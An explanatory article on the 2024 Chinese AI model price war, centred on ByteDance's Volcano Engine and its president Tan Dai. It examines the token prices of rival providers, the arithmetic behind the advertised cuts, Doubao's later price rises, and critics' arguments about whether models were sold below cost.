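# Volcano Engine, Tan Dai and the Chinese AI model price war of 2024

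## Volcano Engine and the price cuts of May 2024

Volcano Engine is the cloud computing company of ByteDance, the Beijing group that owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin. It rents out computing power and sells businesses access to AI models, chiefly ByteDance's own Doubao family. On 15 May 2024 its president, Tan Dai, announced that businesses could use the main Doubao model for 0.8 yuan (about 11 US cents) per million tokens. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that language models process and providers bill for. Tan said the price was 99.3% below the industry's usual level. Within a week Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had cut prices or made models free, and the press was calling it a price war.

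Doubao here refers to the models that Volcano Engine sells to businesses. Another part of ByteDance runs the Doubao app, a consumer chatbot built on those models.

### A late entrant to the cloud

Volcano Engine entered cloud computing around 2020, years after Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Tencent Cloud. *火山引擎重心全面转向商業化，MaaS 上半年毛利率超 55%* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet 晚点 (LatePost), explains that moving a company's data, systems and working processes from one cloud to another is expensive and risky, so a newcomer has few customers it can easily win.

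Volcano Engine tried to establish itself in AI computing, then a small part of the cloud market. Ordinary cloud services run mainly on CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in any computer. AI work depends on GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations in parallel, and on clusters and software designed around them. Few Chinese companies needed GPUs until 2022, when MiniMax and Zhipu, two start-ups developing large language models, began training them on Volcano Engine's machines. ChatGPT appeared a few months later, and demand grew quickly.

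Tan has since defended the choice with an analogy, in an interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr after Volcano Engine's June 2026 conference. He asked whether anyone going back to 2012, the year ByteDance was founded, would have made a big push into desktop search. The analogy implies that conventional cloud was a mature market that a latecomer had little reason to fight over. Cheng published the interview in English in *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices*.

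In 2023, Volcano Engine moved towards selling the use of models, a different business from renting machines to model developers. Headlines collected on DoNews' *火山引擎* page date its cloud platform for training large models to April of that year and Volcano Ark, its platform for selling models, to 28 June. Tan gave a consistent date in 界面新闻's *对话火山引擎谭待* (2026), a June interview in which he recalled deciding three years earlier to push model sales as the most important business, when many in the industry thought that selling tokens lost money. He was speaking with the hindsight of success, but 晚点 also reports that ByteDance gave model sales top priority soon after ChatGPT's arrival.

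ByteDance was late again with its own models. Doubao first appeared in August 2023 under the name Skylark (Yunque in Chinese), and the company tested it internally and with selected partners for about a year, according to the South China Morning Post's *TikTok owner ByteDance launches low-cost Doubao AI models for enterprises* (2024). It went on general sale to outside businesses only with the May 2024 launch. Alibaba had opened its models to business customers in April 2023 and Tencent in September, as Cheyenne Dong of the technology site TechNode noted at the time. ByteDance was therefore new to selling models when it became the first of the big cloud providers to announce a very low price that May.

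Tan was president throughout this period. He said in 2026 that Volcano Engine's goal two years earlier had been a larger share of the overall cloud market, and that he had since narrowed it to cloud services built around AI. Cheng describes a yearly ritual in which Tan sets a revenue target for model sales in January that his team thinks is too high, then raises it by midyear. Caixin (2026) lists Volcano Engine among six ByteDance business units, alongside TikTok and Douyin, whose heads reported directly to the chief executive, Liang Rubo. On 30 July 2026 ByteDance merged the marketing, sales and customer-service staff of Feishu, its office software, with Volcano Engine and put Tan in charge of the combined organisation (Chen and Lv, 2026, *China's ByteDance, Alibaba Merge AI Office Tools in Push to Commercialize AI*).

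### How a customer pays for a model

Tan bet on model-as-a-service (MaaS), the business of selling access to models over an API, an interface that lets a customer's software call a model running on the provider's machines. The customer doesn't buy GPUs or train models. The provider runs the trained model to answer each request, which is called inference, and charges for the tokens processed.

A thousand tokens is about 750 English words. For Chinese text, ByteDance equated 1.25 million tokens with 2 million characters, or 1.6 characters per token. Each provider splits text in its own way, so the same document can have slightly different token counts on two services.

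Providers usually charge one price for input tokens, which the customer sends to the model, and another for output tokens, which the model generates. Output normally costs more because a model can process a whole prompt at once but has to produce its answer one token at a time.

Suppose a shop has a model answer 10,000 customer emails. Each request consists of the email and the shop's rules on refunds and delivery, 3,000 tokens in total, and each reply is 500 tokens. That makes 30 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens. For Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, the flagship that Volcano Engine released in June 2026, 晚点 gives list prices of 6 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens. The shop pays 30 × 6 = 180 yuan for input and 5 × 30 = 150 yuan for output, or 330 yuan in total. The replies are one seventh of the tokens but nearly half of the bill. An input price advertised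 alone can therefore make a model look cheaper than it is, and most of the well-known prices from May 2024 were single prices of this kind.

Most providers quoted prices in yuan per thousand tokens, and one quoted them per ten thousand. Doubao's price of 0.0008 yuan per thousand tokens equals 0.8 yuan per million.

### From 6 to 22 May

Model prices in China had been falling before 2024, though less abruptly. In November 2023, Baidu began counting tokens so that they matched the number of Chinese characters, which lowered its prices by about 20%, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Cloud triggers a fierce battle* (2024) reports that OpenAI had also cut its prices four times since the start of 2023. Over a little more than two weeks in May 2024, one company after another cut prices by 80% or more.

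The table gives prices in yuan per million tokens. The figures for the first five companies come from KrASIA, and those for Tencent and iFlytek from Zheng (2024), in *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*. A dash means that neither report gives the old price.

| Date (2024) | Provider | Model | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2 | New model | 1 input, 2 output |
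| 11 May | Zhipu | GLM-3-Turbo | 5 | 1 |
| 15 May | Volcano Engine (ByteDance) | Doubao Pro | New to the market | 0.8 input |
| 21 May | Alibaba Cloud | Qwen-Long | 20 | 0.5 |
| 21 May | Baidu | Ernie Speed, Ernie Lite | — | Free |
| 22 May | Tencent Cloud | Hunyuan-Lite | — | Free |
| 22 May | Tencent Cloud | Hunyuan-Standard | — | Input down almost 88%, output down 50% |
| 22 May | Tencent Cloud | Hunyuan-Pro | — | Down 70% |
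| 22 May | iFlytek | Spark Lite | — | Free |
| 22 May | iFlytek | Spark3.5 Max | — | 21 |

DeepSeek was then a little-known laboratory backed by High-Flyer, a quantitative investment fund that owned more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs. Its V2 model had 236 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. KrASIA ranked it among the leading Chinese models on both performance and price, and contrasted it with Baidu's Ernie 4.0-8K, which then cost 120 yuan per million tokens. (The article calls DeepSeek's input price "computation" and its output price "inference".) Five days later Zhipu, the start-up that had once trained on Volcano Engine's machines, cut the price of GLM-3-Turbo from 5 yuan to 1 yuan per million tokens.

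Doubao Pro headed a family of nine models launched on 15 May, which also included a cheaper Lite version and models for speech and pictures. It could take in up to 128,000 tokens at a time. Tan's 0.8 yuan was the price for input only. The South China Morning Post and Caixin's *ByteDance Enters AI Arena with Doubao, Offering Ultra-Low Cost and Versatile Applications* (2024) both quoted the price per 1,000 tokens of prompt. The launch coverage included little about the output price. The nearest indication is a reseller's listing for a successor model, OhMyGPT's *doubao-1.5-pro-32k-250115*, which shows the same 0.8 yuan for input and 2 yuan for output. If Doubao Pro had that output price from the start, which is plausible but unproven, the shop's 10,000 emails would have cost 24 yuan for input and 10 for output. Doubao Pro would then have matched DeepSeek-V2's output price and undercut it only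 on input.

Alibaba Cloud responded on 21 May by cutting the prices of several models. The most prominent cut was to Qwen-Long, which fell from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan, below the price of Doubao Pro. Liu Weiguang, who ran Alibaba's public cloud business, said the aim was to speed up the spread of AI applications, and he expected customers to call large models more than 10 billion times a day by the end of the year. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to want new cloud customers. Wallstreetcn noted that the cloud division's revenue had grown by only 3% in its latest reported quarter, to 25.6 billion yuan, and that the group had promised a return to double-digit growth.

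Baidu responded four hours later by making Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite free. Lim (2024), in *The race to lead China’s AI sector heats up*, described them as lighter versions of Ernie, which is more accurate than calling them two of Baidu's flagships, as Zheng did. Baidu's most capable model was Ernie 4.0, the one priced at 120 yuan earlier in the month. Giving away a small model costs a provider much less than giving away a large one, since each answer takes less computing. The next day, Tencent and iFlytek also offered free Lite models and charged for more capable ones.

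iFlytek's top model shows how far the choice of unit could flatter a price. The company advertised Spark3.5 Max at 0.21 yuan, which sounds like the same league as Doubao, but the figure was for 10,000 tokens. Per million it comes to 21 yuan, about 26 times Doubao Pro's input price. Wallstreetcn wrote that commercial models had entered an era of "sub-yuan" or even "zero yuan" prices. For the light models, and for Doubao Pro and Qwen-Long, that was accurate. It did not hold for every company's best model, and at least one developer declined to take part at all: Lee Kai-fu, the chief executive of the start-up 01.AI, said on 21 May that his company's Yi-Large would stay at 20 yuan.

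### The 99.3% comparison

Tan's percentage is arithmetically correct. A price of 0.8 yuan per million tokens is 99.3% lower than 120 yuan (1 − 0.8/120), and the more expensive model costs 150 times as much. Whether the percentage is meaningful depends on where the 120 yuan price came from.

Reports of the launch described the 120 yuan figure in different ways. Lv (2024), in *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector*, gave it as an industry average for models of the same specification, and Pandaily's *ByteDance Released DouBao Large Model* gave it as the general market price for such models. A week later, Wallstreetcn tied it to a single product, a version of Alibaba's top Qwen model that could take in about 30,000 tokens and was listed at exactly 120 yuan.

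Tan's figure of 120 yuan cannot have been an industry average at the prices in force on 15 May. DeepSeek-V2 cost 1 yuan for input, GLM-3-Turbo had just been cut to 1, and Qwen-Long, not yet cut, cost 20. For the mean to reach 120, other models would have had to cost far more than that, but the two most expensive Chinese models in these reports, Alibaba's and Baidu's flagships, cost 120 each, so Tan's figure was the top of the market. The qualification about "the same specification" makes the claim partly right, because a buyer choosing among flagships from the large companies would have found more than one at 120 yuan. But it also assumes that Doubao Pro belonged in that class, and ByteDance did not disclose the model's size, saying that parameter counts were no longer the only measure of ability.

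The size of the saving depends on which rival is used for comparison. Doubao Pro's input price was 96% below Qwen-Long's old price, but only 20% below that of DeepSeek-V2, which had been on sale for nine days.

Tan also compared Doubao with OpenAI at the launch, and the same difficulty arises. The South China Morning Post and Caixin both reported that Doubao cost 99.8% less than GPT-4, which implies a GPT-4 price of roughly 400 yuan per million tokens. But that same week, as Dong reported, OpenAI had introduced a newer and cheaper model, GPT-4o, at 5 dollars (about 36 yuan) per million input tokens. Doubao Pro was about 98% cheaper than GPT-4o. Although that percentage is close to 99.8%, it means OpenAI's model cost about 45 times as much as Doubao Pro, rather than 500 times.

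Some English-language coverage introduced errors in the price. Lv gave Doubao's price as 0.0008 "Chinese cents" per thousand tokens, but the unit should have been yuan. A Chinese cent, or fen, is a hundredth of a yuan, so this understates the price by a factor of 100. The article correctly gives the price of rival models as 12 Chinese cents and reports that Doubao's is 99.3% lower, but 0.0008 cents would be 99.99% lower. Pandaily gives the correct price in yuan but converts it to 0.8 cents, which is ten times too high.

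### Who started it

Lv and the South China Morning Post both wrote in their headlines that ByteDance was starting a price war, and Dong thought its pricing was likely to set one off. KrASIA instead called DeepSeek-V2 the catalyst, and Wallstreetcn wrote that DeepSeek "fired the first shot".

ByteDance did not start the fall in prices. DeepSeek set its price nine days before ByteDance, and Zhipu also moved earlier, on 11 May. Zhipu's reduction was the first cut to an existing model in the table, since DeepSeek and ByteDance were each pricing a new model.

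It may still have turned a contest among smaller developers into one among China's largest technology companies. None of the big cloud providers in the table responded to DeepSeek during the nine days when only DeepSeek and Zhipu offered low prices. Alibaba cut its prices six days after Tan's announcement, Baidu followed that afternoon, and Tencent did so the next day. A cheap model from a rival cloud company was a greater threat to Alibaba than one from a research laboratory, because it could draw away customers who also buy storage and computing. Wallstreetcn interpreted Alibaba's Qwen-Long price cut as a direct challenge to ByteDance.

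The order of the price cuts does not prove that Volcano Engine prompted Alibaba's. Qwen-Long's new price undercut both DeepSeek's and Doubao's, so Alibaba could have been responding to either. Alibaba and Tencent were also already cutting fees for ordinary cloud services in a separate price war that Lim describes, and Alibaba might have decided on its own to do the same with its models. Once one large company had cut its prices, though, the others probably could not wait long to follow. Zhang Junlin, who led research on new technologies at the social media company Sina Weibo, told the news outlet Yicai that internet companies had to match a rival's cut or risk falling behind, because their models had become so similar that little besides price kept customers from switching.

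## Tan Dai's case for low prices in 2024 and higher ones in 2026

Tan did not accept that he was fighting a price war. At the May 2024 launch, he called the new price sustainable and said it was meant for long-term cooperation with customers, according to China Innovation Watch's *ByteDance's AI Surge* (2024). He reasoned that businesses would not experiment with models while trials were expensive. A low price would bring more trials, some of which would lead to regular use. Heavy use would improve the model and lower the cost of answering each request, so the provider could afford the low price.

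The point about trials is strongest for a company that doesn't yet know what a model can do for it, because it pays for failed tests as well as successful ones. Suppose it tests ten ideas, each needing 100 million input tokens, and only one works. The input for all ten tests costs 120,000 yuan at 120 yuan per million tokens, but only 800 yuan at 0.8 yuan per million, which a junior manager could probably approve.

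Price was only one obstacle, however. *大模型落地，如何百公里加速？* (2024), an article on Volcano Engine's July 2024 roadshow in Shanghai, listed three: poor results, high cost and difficult deployment. Many companies doubted that the technology was mature enough to be useful. A lower price could not settle that doubt, but it made it cheaper for them to test the technology.

Dong quoted Tan as saying at the launch that heavy use "polishes a good model". Tan probably meant that developers learn from real requests where a model fails, and can train and test the next version to fix it. His claim that use also lowers costs depends on how providers run their machines.

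### How a provider lowers the cost of a token

Tan attributed the low price to changes in model structure, distributed inference and hybrid scheduling, which runs different kinds of work on shared machines. The launch coverage gave no detail, but all three are standard techniques.

The cost of a token is the hourly cost of running a machine divided by the number of tokens it processes per hour. A hypothetical machine that costs 72 yuan an hour and processes 10,000 tokens a second would handle 36 million tokens an hour, at 2 yuan per million.

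Changing the model's structure can reduce the computation each token needs. A conventional model uses every parameter to process every token. A "mixture of experts" model divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V2 used less than a tenth of its parameters for each token. If such a change lets the imaginary machine process twice as many tokens an hour, the cost falls from 2 yuan to 1. It is unclear whether Doubao Pro worked this way in May 2024.

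Distributed inference spreads a model over many GPUs. To generate a token, a GPU has to read the parameters it needs from its memory, which usually takes longer than the calculation. If it serves 50 customers together, it can use each reading to generate 50 tokens instead of one, in nearly the same time. Memory limits how many customers it can serve at once, because the GPU must also store a record of each conversation. When several GPUs share the model, each holds fewer parameters and has room for more conversations. The provider can also use separate groups of machines for processing prompts, which requires a lot of calculation, and writing answers, which requires fast memory.

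Hybrid scheduling reduces idle time. The imaginary machine costs 72 yuan an hour whether or not anyone uses it, so if customers keep it busy only half the time, the cost per million tokens rises from 2 yuan to 4. The provider can fill the quiet hours with less urgent work, such as training or data processing, which then takes on a share of the cost, and pause it when customers return. Matching work to hardware also helps. Tan told 界面新闻 in June 2026 that the video model Seedance needs less high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory fitted to top AI chips, so Volcano Engine can run it on cheaper chips and leave the best ones for coding models.

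These techniques work better under heavy use, because more customers mean fuller batches and a steadier load. But once the machines are full, extra demand requires more machines, and the cost per token stops falling unless the model or the software improves.

Huang Qingchun, a writer for the business site Huxiu, denied in *字节开始跟你算账了* (2026) that there was any such economy of scale. He contrasted chatbots with apps such as WeChat and Douyin, where each additional user costs almost nothing, and argued that a chatbot's total computing cost rises as its users become more active. The total does rise, but the cost per token can fall at the same time. If users consume ten times as many tokens and each token costs half as much, the total cost is five times as large. Huang was writing about the Doubao app, most of whose users pay nothing, whereas Volcano Engine's API customers pay for every token.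 More API use is therefore a problem only if the price per token is below the cost of serving it.

### Tan's expectations in December 2024

By the end of 2024 Tan regarded token consumption as the best measure of which company was leading the market. Unlike a benchmark score or a signed contract, it shows that customers are using a model. But it also rises when a model takes more words to do the same job.

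A change Volcano Engine made in October 2025 illustrates the problem. Doubao 1.6 had a "deep thinking" mode, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The mode improved results by 31% on average, but customers used it for only 18% of their requests because it was slow and expensive. Volcano Engine then introduced four lengths of thinking. At the low setting, the model produced 77.5% fewer output tokens with no loss of quality, according to datayuan's *火山引擎发布豆包系列模型升级,披露日均tokens超30万亿*. For a given number of tasks, customers were better off but used fewer tokens, so the provider would have done worse by Tan's measure.

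When 36Kr asked Tan in June 2026 which metric mattered most, he said token revenue. He still defended his earlier emphasis on consumption, noting that competitors now call their divisions "token business units" (Cheng). Revenue is the better test of his later argument because it rises only if customers pay for the additional tokens.

Tan also said in December 2024 that billing by token was an early stage and might give way to billing by value. A business might then pay for each complaint resolved, for example, however many tokens the model used. Volcano Engine has since moved only slightly away from billing by token. In November 2025 it launched a coding model by subscription at 40 yuan a month, or 9.9 yuan for the first month, according to The Star's *ByteDance unveils China’s most affordable AI coding agent at just US$1.30* (2025). The subscription hides the token count from customers but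 still charges them for access rather than results. In mid-2026 the company still priced its main models, including those for video, per million tokens.

At the time, he advised company heads to use the chatbot themselves before deciding where to apply AI. By 2026 he was recommending a fuller approach, in which companies give employees good tools, let them experiment widely, and then build the methods that work into fixed procedures. He said then that everyone believed in AI but companies were still unsure how to apply it.

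Tan's longest-range prediction was that computing would be rebuilt around AI workloads, an approach he called "AI cloud-native". Yangfan Chuhai's *火山引擎攻势凶猛,用AI把云重做一遍* describes how Tan presented the idea in 2025. He argued that the main unit of software had been the website in the PC era and the app in the mobile era, and would be the agent in the AI era. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out multi-step tasks. Volcano Engine was therefore redesigning its computing, storage and networks around the GPU and adding tools for building agents.

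If this prediction is right, cheap tokens could also attract customers for other cloud services, because an agent needs storage, databases and security as well as a model. When someone asked Tan in late 2024 why he needed a cloud business if selling model access could make money, he replied that the two were not alternatives, since agents would use ordinary cloud services. In 2026 he suggested that conventional cloud might remain a $100 billion market while AI cloud grew to $1 trillion. This is a guess about an industry whose size he admits people keep underestimating, and he has an interest in the larger figure.

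### Doubao's list prices after May 2024

The table gives the prices of Doubao's main general model in yuan per million tokens. The 2025 prices come from the reseller OhMyGPT for Doubao 1.5 Pro and from Zhou Chunmei's *使用成本降至三分之一* (2025) for Doubao 1.6. The prices for Doubao 2.0 Pro come from Xinyue (2026), and those for Doubao 2.1 Pro come from Securities Times' *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026).

| Date | Model | Input | Output | Length of input covered |
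|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Doubao Pro | 0.8 | — | — |
| January 2025 | Doubao 1.5 Pro | 0.8 | 2 | — |
| June 2025 | Doubao 1.6 | 0.8 | 8 | Up to 32,000 tokens |
| February 2026 | Doubao 2.0 Pro | 3.2 | 16 | Up to 32,000 tokens |
| June 2026 | Doubao 2.1 Pro | 6 | 30 | Any |

The input price rose 7.5-fold in two years, from 0.8 to 6 yuan. It was still 0.8 yuan in June 2025 but had quadrupled by February 2026. The output price began rising earlier and, if the reseller's figure is right, went up 15-fold in the 17 months from January 2025.

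Volcano Engine was still advertising low prices in December 2024, when Tan introduced a model that could interpret images, priced at 3 yuan per million tokens. The Star's *TikTok parent ByteDance intensifies China AI rivalry with 85% price cut* (2024) treated this as a reduction, but the model was new and had no earlier price. The 85% figure implies a comparison with a price of 20 yuan.

The company also presented Doubao 1.6 as a price cut, but for some customers it was an increase. Yicai Global (2025) reported that it was 63% cheaper than Doubao 1.5, at as little as 2.60 yuan per million tokens. That figure matches the average price for a mix of three input tokens to one output token: (3 × 0.8 + 8) ÷ 4 = 2.6. At the reseller's prices, the same mix on Doubao 1.5 Pro cost (3 × 0.8 + 2) ÷ 4 = 1.1 yuan, less than half as much. A 63% cut to 2.60 yuan implies an original price of about 7 yuan,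 so the comparison was probably with a more expensive deep-thinking version of Doubao 1.5. Doubao 1.6 had the same price per token with deep thinking on or off, so customers who needed deep thinking saved money, while those who had been using Doubao 1.5 without it paid more.

Volcano Engine added a "savings plan" when it released Doubao 1.8 in December 2025, according to DoNews. Its price increase in February 2026 came while prices were rising across the industry, but its next one came when others were cutting theirs. Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) describes a wave of cuts in the weeks before Doubao 2.1 Pro appeared, including a 75% reduction by DeepSeek for its V4-Pro model. Volcano Engine joined in a week before its own increase by offering a smaller version of Seedance 2.0 at half the price of the original. By October, Yicai Global's *Chinese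 LLM Firms Launch Double 11 Campaigns to Boost Token Awareness* found the leading Chinese developers' token prices largely unchanged, even during the country's biggest shopping festival.

Doubao 2.1 Pro also has a price of 1.2 yuan for cached input, which is text the model has already processed in an earlier request. The provider stores the results and reuses them, so repeated text costs a fifth as much as new text. At full prices, the shop with 10,000 emails would pay 330 yuan. If 2,500 of the 3,000 input tokens in each request are the same shop rules, it would pay about 30 yuan for cached input, 30 for new input and 150 for output, or 210 in total. The job would have cost about 34 yuan in 2024, assuming an output price of 2 yuan, so caching reduces the increase from nearly tenfold to about sixfold.

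Agents benefit more, because they send the whole history of a task back to the model at each step. According to Zhang's *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线*, Volcano Engine put the combined cost of Doubao 2.1 Pro in coding and agent work at 1.96 yuan per million tokens. If this is a simple average over all tokens, at least 84% must be cached input and no more than 2.6% can be output. For example, a mix of 89% cached input, 10% new input and 1% output averages 1.97 yuan. The company's figure is plausible for a long agent task but is a poor guide to costs for the shop, whose mix averages 6 yuan.

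Customers could also choose cheaper models. The Turbo version of Doubao 2.1 costs half as much as Pro. Input for Doubao 2.0 Lite cost 0.6 yuan, less than for the original Doubao Pro, and the company said the Lite model outperformed Doubao 1.8, its main model two months earlier. So the price of the best Doubao model rose steeply, while the input price for a given level of ability kept falling.

### The argument from value

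Tan said in June 2026 that prices had fallen in 2024 because models "were only worth that much at the time". The Chinese original of the 36Kr interview adds that this was because models could only power chatbots then. He argued that models that can do production work create more value, so providers can charge more for them. He told reporters the same week that the value of a token was rising faster than its list price, so customers were getting a better deal even as they paid more.

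His argument depends on a threshold of ability. According to China Electronics News's (2026) summary of his conference speech, a model past this threshold can deliver finished work, whereas a person must check and finish the work of a less able model. He named Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the first model to pass it in coding and agent work. For Doubao 2.1 Pro, he offered a demonstration in which the model worked on a chip design for almost 18 hours, went through nine rounds of revision and produced 1,303 lines of code that passed simulation and testing. Because the seller chose this demonstration, it shows that such work is possible but not how often it succeeds.

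For video, Tan's evidence was when customers used the models. They had used earlier ones more at weekends than on weekdays, as they would a toy, but after Seedance 2.0 the weekday load was more than twice the weekend load. This is good evidence that people use Seedance 2.0 at work, though the figures are Volcano Engine's own.

Tan said that he set prices so that a customer's gain from adopting a model was at least two to three times the cost of switching to it, rather than working backwards from a target profit margin. Let *V* be the cost of a job done the old way, *P* the price of doing it with the model, and *C* the switching cost per job. His rule is then *V* − *P* ≥ 2*C* or 3*C*, so the maximum price is *V* − 2*C* under the more lenient version.

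He illustrated this with advertising, where one second of film might once have cost 100 yuan to shoot and now costs a few yuan with Seedance. The list price is even lower, at about 0.95 yuan per second. TechNode's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 video model costs about $0.14 per second* (2026) reported 46 yuan per million tokens and about 308,880 tokens for a 15-second clip, or 14.2 yuan per clip. Tan may have been allowing for discarded attempts. At 3 yuan per usable second, generating a 30-second advertisement costs 90 yuan and saves 2,910 yuan compared with shooting it. If retraining staff and changing procedures costs 30,000 yuan, the company reaches Tan's threshold after 21 to 31 advertisements.

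The example also shows that his rule does little to determine the price. With those numbers and a few hundred advertisements, Volcano Engine could charge many times as much and still satisfy the rule. Something else must be keeping the price down, most likely competition or a wish to expand the market.

### Whether both explanations can hold

In 2024 Tan attributed the low price to falling costs, and in 2026 he attributed that same 2024 price to the models' low value. These explanations are compatible because costs determine the lowest price a provider can sustain, while value determines the most a customer will pay. Better engineering could have made a price of 0.8 yuan sustainable at a time when few businesses had a use for a model at 120 yuan.

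Neither explains why Tan chose 0.8 yuan rather than 5 or 10. Competition is a better explanation, since DeepSeek was already charging 1 yuan and a newcomer to the market had to give customers a reason to try it. Tan's later account leaves out this competition. It is also hard to reconcile with his earlier case for experiments, which assumed that businesses would find valuable uses for the models of the time. He could answer that cheap trials were worthwhile even if most failed, but that still rates the models more highly than his later view that they were only good for chatbots.

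The 2026 increase is harder to explain by cost alone if engineering kept making tokens cheaper, though Doubao 2.1 Pro may need more computing than its predecessors. A shortage of GPUs may also have played a part, since a higher price would ration them whatever the value of the work. When 36Kr's interviewer pointed out that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had raised its prices three times because demand exceeded supply, Tan replied only that a good model which creates high value can make more money. DeepSeek's 75% cut a month earlier suggests that competition can still bring prices down after models become useful.

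Tan still told the June 2026 conference that he wanted better models at lower cost, and the company advertised Doubao 2.1 Pro as nearly 80% cheaper to use than Anthropic's leading model. As in 2024, it compared itself with an expensive rival, but DeepSeek charged 0.025 yuan for cached input on V4-Pro, one forty-eighth of Doubao's price.

### Customer loyalty

Critics say that customers who buy models over an API have no loyalty and will move to whichever model is best or cheapest. Tan replies that this was once true of cloud computing too. Early providers sold only servers, which customers could easily replace, and loyalty developed as providers added more products. He says that companies still use AI superficially, such as to help programmers write code faster, and that replacing a model will be much harder once it is part of a company's security systems or core production. He adds that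 almost none of the 100 largest customers he counted in December 2025 had left by June.

Six months is a short test, and a customer can stay with Volcano Engine while giving most of its new work to a rival. The comparison with cloud is also weaker than it looks, because moving a company's data is difficult, while a well-designed program can often switch models with modest changes and some testing. Any lock-in would probably come from the tools, permissions and records around the model.

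This matters to Tan because of his own pricing rule. When customers can switch easily, a small difference in price or quality is enough to lose them. With deeper integration, a rival must offer a larger advantage to win them over, and Volcano Engine has more room to raise prices. Its new Doubao-Seed-Evolving service also gives customers less reason to switch, because it is updated two to four times a month through the same connection and they can get the latest Doubao model without choosing again. But Tan also told 36Kr that no amount of investment would help an uncompetitive model, and he said that what the market still lacked was better models.

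## The objections of rivals and critics, and the evidence on cost

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that he believed the large companies were losing money on their models. He was speaking to an offshoot of 36Kr, in an interview that the newsletter ChinaTalk later translated. DeepSeek had set its prices by adding a small margin to its costs, he said, on the principle that it would neither subsidise customers nor make exorbitant profits. He dismissed Zhipu's price cut because it applied to an entry-level model, and considered ByteDance the first real follower because it priced its flagship to match DeepSeek's. He said that large companies' models cost much more to run than his own, so he had not expected anyone to match DeepSeek's price at a loss, but the contest had come to follow the "familiar subsidy-burning logic of the internet era".

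He was alluding to contests such as the one in ride-hailing, where companies sold rides below cost to win users and hoped to recover the money later. Wallstreetcn had made the same comparison in May.

### Whether Doubao sold below cost

Liang knew his own costs but gave no figures for ByteDance's, and based his argument on the design of the models. His interviewer noted that most Chinese developers copied the structure of Llama, Meta's open model, which Liang estimated to be two generations behind the best in inference cost. DeepSeek-V2 instead used "multi-head latent attention", which compresses the stored record of each conversation. According to the introduction to the interview, this cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount, so the same memory could hold roughly 8 to 20 times as many conversations. ByteDance could hardly have copied the design in the nine days between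 V2's release and Doubao's launch.

It may have had other savings, such as a smaller model or spare machines. Costs were also falling at other large companies. KrASIA reported that Baidu had lowered the inference cost of its Ernie model to 1% of the original level. After a cut of that size, a model that once cost 120 yuan per million tokens to run would cost 1.20 yuan, close to the prices of May 2024. *LLM price war may lead to 'catfish effect'* (Li, 2025) quotes Zhang Tong, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, as saying that "low pricing doesn't mean losses."

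The margin also depends on how heavily the servers are used. KrASIA estimated that one of High-Flyer's servers could earn at most $35.40 an hour, with a gross margin above 70% at full use. The server would then cost at most $10.60 an hour to run. If that cost stays the same when demand is low, the margin falls to about 40% at half load and to zero at 30% load. So Liang's claim of a small margin and KrASIA's estimate of a large one could both be correct for the same price.

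Tan's answer, given to 36Kr in June 2026, is that Volcano Engine has pursued "scale with gross margin" since its founding, and that the margin comes first (Cheng). That includes 2024, but he gave no figure. He also described the 2024 price as sustainable, which doesn't prove much because ByteDance could easily have sustained a loss. At the launch, Tan said that Doubao was processing 120 billion text tokens a day (Lv), and ByteDance's own products probably accounted for many of them. At 0.8 yuan per million, all 120 billion would have brought in 96,000 yuan a day, or 35 million yuan a year. Even if they had cost twice that to serve, the annual loss would have been only 35 million yuan.

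Every answer takes some computing, so Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek were necessarily offering their free models below cost. Liang's example, however, was ByteDance's flagship, which was not free.

The clearest evidence on what cheap tokens earn comes from SiliconFlow, a smaller company that rents GPUs, runs open models such as DeepSeek's on them, and sells the tokens. China AI Dispatch's *The Toll Booth* describes the prospectus it filed for a Hong Kong listing in 2026. Its public cloud business had a gross margin of minus 119% in 2025, so it spent 2.19 yuan for every yuan of sales. Volcano Engine also sells access to DeepSeek's models, and 晚点 reports that it earns a positive gross margin on them, as on all its other model services. 晚点 attributes this partly to better use of GPUs and partly to Volcano Engine not having paid to develop those models. Volcano Engine can therefore profit from hosting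 the kind of model on which SiliconFlow loses heavily. This weakens Liang's assumption that a large company must have higher costs, although he was comparing the companies' own models, and in 2024.

Volcano Engine may therefore have sold Doubao Pro at a loss in May 2024, but this is unproven. The later price rise would fit a plan to recover early losses. But such a plan works best when rivals have left the market, and DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba were still selling models in 2026.

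### The fine print of May 2024

Other critics thought the advertised percentages exaggerated the cuts. Li Dahai, chief executive of the start-up ModelBest, which had lowered its own prices, said the price war had "some marketing elements", though he expected prices to keep falling (China Daily's *LLM price war sees cream rise to top*). Wang Fei and Wang Yuxia of the Chinese think tank CCID observed in 2024 that the free models were mainly lightweight ones, but that companies had also cut the prices of their main models.

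Baidu's terms support the criticism. Chen and Zheng (2024) reported in *Baidu Follows Alibaba’s Steep LLM Price Cut* that Baidu's free offer was open to all business users. But it covered only the two lighter models, so a customer that needed Ernie 4.0 gained nothing.

Alibaba's cut is harder to dismiss. Its headline figure of 97% was for input to Qwen-Long, but the output price also fell, by 90%, according to China Innovation Watch, so customers saved at least 90% whatever their mix of input and output. Tencent cut the price of Hunyuan-Standard by almost 88% for input but only 50% for output, according to Zheng. A law firm that had the model summarise long contracts would have saved close to 88%, while a publisher that had it write long articles from short instructions would have saved little more than half. Doubao Pro was also a main model, but its advertised price covered only input.

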